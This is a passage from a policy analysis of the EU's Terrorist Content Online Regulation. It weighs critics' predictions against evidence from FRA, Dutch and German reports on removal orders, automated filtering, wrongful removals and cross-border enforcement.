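Some of the law's critics thought it too weak. The Counter Extremism Project, a group that campaigns against extremist content and has its own detection tool, eGLYPH, welcomed the Commission's proposal but wanted the one-hour deadline to start at upload. It complained in EUbusiness' *European Commission’s proposal on terrorist content needs to protect EU citizens* (2018) that an extremist video can receive hundreds of views in two hours, and asked the EU to make companies use tools such as eGLYPH. A platform could meet such a deadline only by screening everything users post, so the change would in effect have made filters compulsory. The group had an interest in that outcome, but its proposal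 fits the evidence on speed better than the Commission's does, because the British figures also start from publication. To answer it, one has to argue that filters' errors do more harm than the extra hours online, and evidence of how fast propaganda spreads can't settle that.

Tech Against Terrorism, which helps companies deal with terrorist use of their services and has received funding from a United Nations counter-terrorism body, thought the law would fail on small platforms. Jacob Berntsson, its head of policy and research, said in Southey's *Statement on the passing of the EU regulation* (2021) that most small platforms would find the one-hour limit "nigh on impossible" to implement effectively. Terrorists choose small platforms because these lack staff and money, so Berntsson expected the law to harm the platforms without achieving its purpose.

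The Commission had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same fact, refusing to exempt small companies because terrorists were moving to them. But its own consultation included the case of a small European cloud company that had put as much as half its staff into a moderation system, found no illegal content and had to move them to other work. The final text makes some allowance for size. Authorities must consider a platform's resources when they set penalties, and under recital 42, only exposed platforms are expected to have a contact point that is reachable at any time. The deadline, however, is the same for everyone. As Tech Against Terrorism's *Digital Services Act & Terrorist Content Online Regulation* points out, the Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online platforms, requires a company to act on an order "without undue delay". A similar rule here would have met much of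 Berntsson's objection.

Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party MEP, negotiated the text for the Greens/EFA group but still opposed it. His *Controversial EU anti-terror internet regulation TERREG adopted* lists "important partial successes": no duty to use upload filters, explicit protection for journalism, art and science, and an exception from the one-hour limit for small and non-commercial operators. The last is overstated, because the regulation allows for technical and operational difficulties but contains no exception for small or non-commercial platforms as such.

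Breyer's main remaining objection was to cross-border orders without a judge, which he thought would reduce free expression across the EU to the level of its most restrictive member. He predicted that the courts would annul the law, but it remains in force. He also complained that it doesn't oblige platforms to report criminal terrorist speech to the police. That complaint is too sweeping, since recital 41 calls for them to report content that involves an imminent threat to life. *Negotiating Fundamental Rights* (2023), an academic study of the campaign, agrees with Breyer about the gains and describes activists as "partially successful" in influencing the text.

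Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that supports Wikipedia, was less impressed by the changes. Its EU policy officer, Anna Mazgal, says in its *TERREG* that upload filters are "no longer mandatory, but optional", and adds that platforms may still use them. Mazgal had lobbied for the journalism exemption with the French and German branches of Reporters Without Borders, but would have preferred a better law to a list of exceptions. Mazgal also considers the one-hour limit unworkable for a volunteer-run project, and notes that the law doesn't distinguish between commercial and non-commercial platforms. The regulation's text supports Mazgal rather than Breyer on that last point.

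## The disputed predictions and the record since 2022

The regulation has applied since June 2022, but authorities issued the first removal orders only in 2023. Much of the evidence on its effects comes from FRA, which studied the law at the Commission's request. Between July 2024 and January 2025, FRA interviewed 62 people from competent authorities, platforms, civil society and academia. It also did desk research on all 27 member states and used Europol data. Some of the platforms with the most relevant experience refused to take part, and FRA does not present its findings as representative.

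### Whether the law drives automation

Kayyali expected the law to push platforms into filtering, and supporters replied that no authority can require a filter. Both can be right, because the pressure is indirect. An authority can declare a platform exposed to terrorist content after two final removal orders within 12 months, which obliges the platform to take specific measures.

By October 2025, authorities had done this to at least seven services. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur began with SoundCloud. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, followed with six services. The Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation* (2026) gives the dates for those six.

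| Service | Country | Declared exposed | Removal orders received |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoundCloud | Germany | 2023 | 2 |
| TikTok | Ireland | 13 November 2024 | 191 by the end of 2024 |
| X | Ireland | 13 November 2024 | 43 by the end of 2024 |
| Instagram | Ireland | 13 November 2024 | 23 by the end of 2024 |
| Facebook | Ireland | 16 December 2024 | 33 by the end of 2024 |
| Pinterest | Ireland | 11 September 2025 | Two or more |
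| WhatsApp Channels | Ireland | 16 October 2025 | Two or more |

SoundCloud and TikTok came under the same duty after receiving very different numbers of orders. Some officials told FRA that two orders is a low threshold for a large platform, where some terrorist content is almost certain to appear.

It is much less clear what the platforms did next. The Bundesnetzagentur considered SoundCloud's measures appropriate. But in October 2025, eleven months after the first Irish decisions, Coimisiún na Meán's *Further determinations made under Terrorist Content Online Regulation (TCOR)* (2025) described the regulator as still seeking details from TikTok, X and Meta, so it apparently lacked a full picture of what they had changed.

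German platforms removed 16,771 items under specific measures in 2024, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Transparency Report 2024 on addressing terrorist content online published* (2025). That is almost five times the number of removal orders that all member states issued between July 2023 and October 2026. A few orders can therefore lead to far more removals than they require. The total doesn't measure how many of these items software found, or how many the platforms would have removed anyway.

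A platform that does too little also risks a fine, which gives it a reason to filter more strictly. The Bundesnetzagentur has opened proceedings against a German provider over allegedly insufficient measures, according to heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026). In 2025 that provider received 24 of the 28 orders that other European countries sent to German platforms through the federal police.

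FRA's interviews support Kayyali's account of the incentive. People from all three professional groups said that the duty to take specific measures is likely to create strong pressure to use automated tools. Some officials saw changing how platforms moderate as one of the law's aims, and one said of the providers, "We are putting some pressure on them."

The interviews also cast doubt on human oversight as a safeguard. Platform staff said that a person generally checks what a classifier flags, but that software blocks hash matches automatically. Outsourced moderators may have only 10 to 20 seconds for each item and a limit on how many doubtful cases they can pass to specialists. One interviewee said that during high-risk events, such as protests, a platform takes down everything its software flags and reviews it later, sometimes after 24 hours.

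It is hard to establish how much of this results from the regulation. Interviewees also blamed cost-cutting for the loss of human moderators, and said that companies focused far more on the Digital Services Act. Under that act, platforms reported more than 10 billion moderation decisions across all types of content in the first half of 2025, more than half of them fully automated. Most of the officials and platform staff FRA interviewed had no practical experience of specific measures. They could explain why a platform might filter more, but could not say how much the regulation had increased filtering.

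### Whether lawful material disappears

Kayyali predicted that platforms would delete evidence and journalism. Supporters relied on the exemption for such material and on human review to prevent this. The German complaint figures offer a limited test. Users complained about 141 of the removals that platforms made under specific measures in 2024, and the platforms reinstated 20 items. In 2025, users made 42 complaints and platforms reinstated seven items, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026).

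The 20 reinstatements amount to about 0.12% of the removals in 2024, but this figure doesn't measure how often removals were wrong. Users can complain only if they know about the removal, and FRA heard that some platforms immediately block the whole account of anyone they suspect of a terrorism violation. Some also close appeals that nobody has dealt with after a set period, such as 48 hours. But people who post real propaganda have little reason to complain, so an accurate system would also produce few complaints. SoundCloud was the only German platform that FRA knew to be under specific measures by the end of 2024, so the figures probably concern audio and are a poor guide to how platforms treat war footage.

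The most favourable evidence comes from the Netherlands, where the justice ministry's research centre (WODC) commissioned an evaluation of the authority that issues removal orders. *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026) draws on 28 interviews, a document review and case studies in three other countries. The evaluators found no sign of structural errors, systematic removal of lawful material or chilling effects. The authority's staff search for content by hand, and usually more than one person assesses each item. They take no action on about three quarters of the flagged material, because it falls into a legal grey area or has already gone offline.

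This is good evidence that one authority works carefully. But nobody had objected to or appealed against a Dutch order, so no court had tested the authority's judgement. It had also never declared a platform exposed, which the evaluators considered a missed opportunity. Their findings therefore concern orders that trained officials wrote one at a time, whereas Kayyali was mainly worried about filters.

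FRA was more critical and concluded that Muslims and Arabic speakers face a heightened risk of wrongful removal by authorities and platforms. Arabic words can mean different things in different dialects, and developers have less training data for many languages outside the major ones. Authorities and platforms also rely on official lists of terrorist organisations, and most of the listed groups are jihadist, so a refugee who writes about Syria or Afghanistan is more likely to mention one than someone who writes about Belgium.

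About 84% of the removal orders that authorities had sent through Europol's shared system by March 2025 concerned jihadist content, and 13% concerned right-wing extremism. Jihadists carried out 24 of the 58 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2024 (41%), including the most lethal ones. Because the orders are so concentrated, mistakes in them are likely to fall mostly on one kind of speech. The difference between 84% and 41% doesn't prove bias, since attacks are a poor measure of how much propaganda each movement publishes. Several interviewees said that orders increased after the attacks of 7 October 2023 and mainly targeted pro-Palestinian content.

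The best-documented errors show how moderation can discriminate, but they happened before the regulation applied, so it did not cause them. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy, reviewed Meta's moderation during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. It found that Meta had removed too much Arabic content and enforced its rules less strictly in Hebrew. Meta's classifier appeared to make more errors on Palestinian Arabic than on other varieties. Meta had also blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, which resembles the name of a listed armed group. This hid posts about one of Islam's holiest mosques from search results.

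FRA's interviewees said classifiers have improved considerably since then, but thought people tend to overestimate them. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the gap between Arabic and other languages has narrowed, because platforms' reports under the regulation don't break removals down by language or region. An official also told FRA, referring to removals under the platforms' own criteria, "We cannot know how much legitimate content is taken down."

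Civil society experts and academics told FRA that takedowns had affected people who document human rights abuses, because their material concerns terrorism even though it has value as evidence. This agrees with what the Syrian Archive had found on YouTube. But FRA did not count these cases or identify which ones resulted from the regulation.

Platforms can also remove similar material for reasons unrelated to filters. In 2025 YouTube removed the channels of Palestinian rights groups, reportedly because of US sanctions, so neither a better classifier nor repeal of the regulation would have prevented the removals.

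### Whether governments abuse cross-border orders

Critics feared that an authoritarian government would use the regulation to censor material hosted elsewhere in the EU. They usually cited Hungary, but the European Commission did not list it among the countries that had issued orders by the end of 2023. The Commission knew of at least 349 orders, from Spain, Romania, France, Germany, Czechia and Austria.

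The Netherlands later became one of the heaviest users of removal orders, issuing about 330 in 2024 and 2025, around a fifth of the EU total. Germany's federal police issued 245 in 2025, roughly half as many as the year before, and sent 203 of them to platforms outside Germany. The Irish police issued only one that year. Cross-border orders are thus common, which makes the check by the platform's home state important.

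The officials FRA interviewed said this check had not invalidated any orders. That offers limited reassurance, because some of them had not examined the orders closely. One, who trusted other European authorities, said, "I don't always open the file to see the content." Others reviewed every order or said that they would. Officials also disagreed about which country's interpretation of terrorist content should apply, so two careful reviewers could reach different conclusions about the same post.

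Ireland matters most here because it is responsible for supervising TikTok, X and Meta. According to Garda Síochána's *Terrorist Content Online Regulation Transparency Report 2025* (2026), the Irish police scrutinised no orders under Article 4 in 2025. The police describe themselves as the authority for issuing orders and Coimisiún na Meán as the authority for specific measures and penalties, but they name no authority for reviewing foreign orders. Their figure may therefore not cover all scrutiny of orders in Ireland. The Commission has decided to take Ireland, Bulgaria and Portugal to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to meet certain obligations under the regulation, according to *Digital and Data Regulation*, a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox.

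The clearest sign that authorities make mistakes comes from Germany, where the federal police received objections to six removal orders in 2025 and all six succeeded, heise online reported. If all six orders were issued that year, they make up about 2.4% of the year's total. An objection can succeed because of a formal defect, so the posts were not necessarily lawful. Still, the issuing authority corrected more orders in one year than were corrected through the cross-border check in all the cases known to FRA's interviewees.

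By the end of 2024, FRA had found no case in which a platform or uploader had challenged an order in court. Officials thought this was because they targeted only obvious terrorist content. Civil society experts and platform staff pointed to obstacles, such as having to sue in a foreign country over a post that will no longer be relevant by the time the court rules. Both explanations could be true, and the absence of cases can't show which matters more.

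Campaigners have tried to avoid this problem by challenging the rules themselves, which doesn't require an uploader willing to defend a particular post. In November 2023 six organisations brought such a case before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. FRA notes that national courts had previously struck down a similar duty to remove terrorist content within an hour.

None of this is evidence of a politically motivated order, but outsiders would struggle to spot one because authorities only have to publish basic totals. Spain also reports which platforms received its orders and what type of terrorism the orders concerned. If every country did this, outsiders could more easily see whether a government was targeting its opponents.

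### Whether removal orders work and are needed

Supporters predicted that a binding order would get terrorist content removed where voluntary cooperation had failed. The Commission's November 2026 evaluation offers some support for this. Member states issued more than 3,400 removal orders between July 2023 and October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026). As of April 2025, 92% of orders had led to the content being removed.

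Officials told FRA that most platforms also met the one-hour deadline. Others were late by 15 minutes to a couple of days, and some officials were content to wait up to 24 hours. This suggests that those officials did not consider every item urgent enough to remove within an hour. In the Netherlands, platforms complied with almost every order in time, and the authority imposed no fines.

The Dutch evaluators found that the delay before a removal order was issued was longer than the delay after it. Officials had to assess the content, complete the paperwork and ask the police whether removal would disrupt an investigation. Terrorist content could stay online meanwhile. This supports the doubt about how much time the one-hour rule saves.

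Authorities used non-binding referrals far more than removal orders, sending almost 190,000 referrals and 3,400 orders over the same period. The orders, which are the law's main new instrument, therefore account for less than 2% of official requests.

Germany also prefers referrals to removal orders. Its federal police sent 7,240 referrals in 2023, 17,045 in 2024 and 29,792 in 2025, while the number of removal orders fell by half in 2025. Platforms complied with more than 90% of the 2025 referrals, about the same share as for removal orders across the EU. The comparison is rough because German referrals can also concern other criminal content.

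Many officials considered removal orders necessary even though platforms readily comply with referrals. They told FRA that platforms had become more responsive since the regulation took effect because companies knew that a binding order and a fine could follow. This is plausible, and would mean that the power to issue orders is useful even when authorities don't use it. But platforms were already removing most of the content Europol referred to them before the law existed, and no comparison separates the effect of the threat of orders from that of the Digital Services Act or the companies' own efforts. The Dutch authority, which uses only removal orders, could provide a useful comparison if it adopts the evaluators' suggestion to examine referrals as an additional tool.

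Relying on referrals weakens the safeguards that supporters cited in defence of the law. A referral doesn't give the uploader a right to a home-state review, and authorities don't have to report how many they send. FRA heard that some platforms may trust the authority and delete the item without much review, particularly if they have few experts. A platform that does so is acting under its own rules, so the regulation doesn't require it to preserve the material for six months. A referral can therefore be worse than a removal order for an archive or a war crimes investigator.

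Removal orders have also tended to miss the platforms that worried the Commission most in 2018. By the end of 2023, only 13 platforms had received one. More platforms received orders in 2024, but most orders still went to a few large social media companies. Some officials told FRA that they concentrate on those companies because they offer a "bigger pool of fish". Smaller platforms can be hard to find, and those outside the EU often have no legal representative there, although the law requires them to appoint one.

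The effect on terrorism is harder still to measure. The Dutch evaluators concluded that the law clearly works for individual items, since platforms remove almost everything the authority orders them to. They could not tell whether it had reduced the total amount of terrorist content or improved national security. Nobody had measured the amount before the law applied, officials find only part of it, and users can move to other platforms or to encrypted services that the regulation doesn't cover. The 92% is also a share of removal orders, so it doesn't show how much of the terrorist content online was removed.

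FRA recommended that the Commission consider letting platforms contest a doubtful order before they remove anything, and requiring authorities to report their referrals. It also suggested reviewing the reference to "glorification" in the definition of terrorist content, which many interviewees found hard to apply. The Commission had announced in February 2026 that it would complete its evaluation of the law (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission announced revision of Terrorist Content Online Regulation*, 2026). FRA wants another evaluation once people have used the law's remedies enough to show whether they work.
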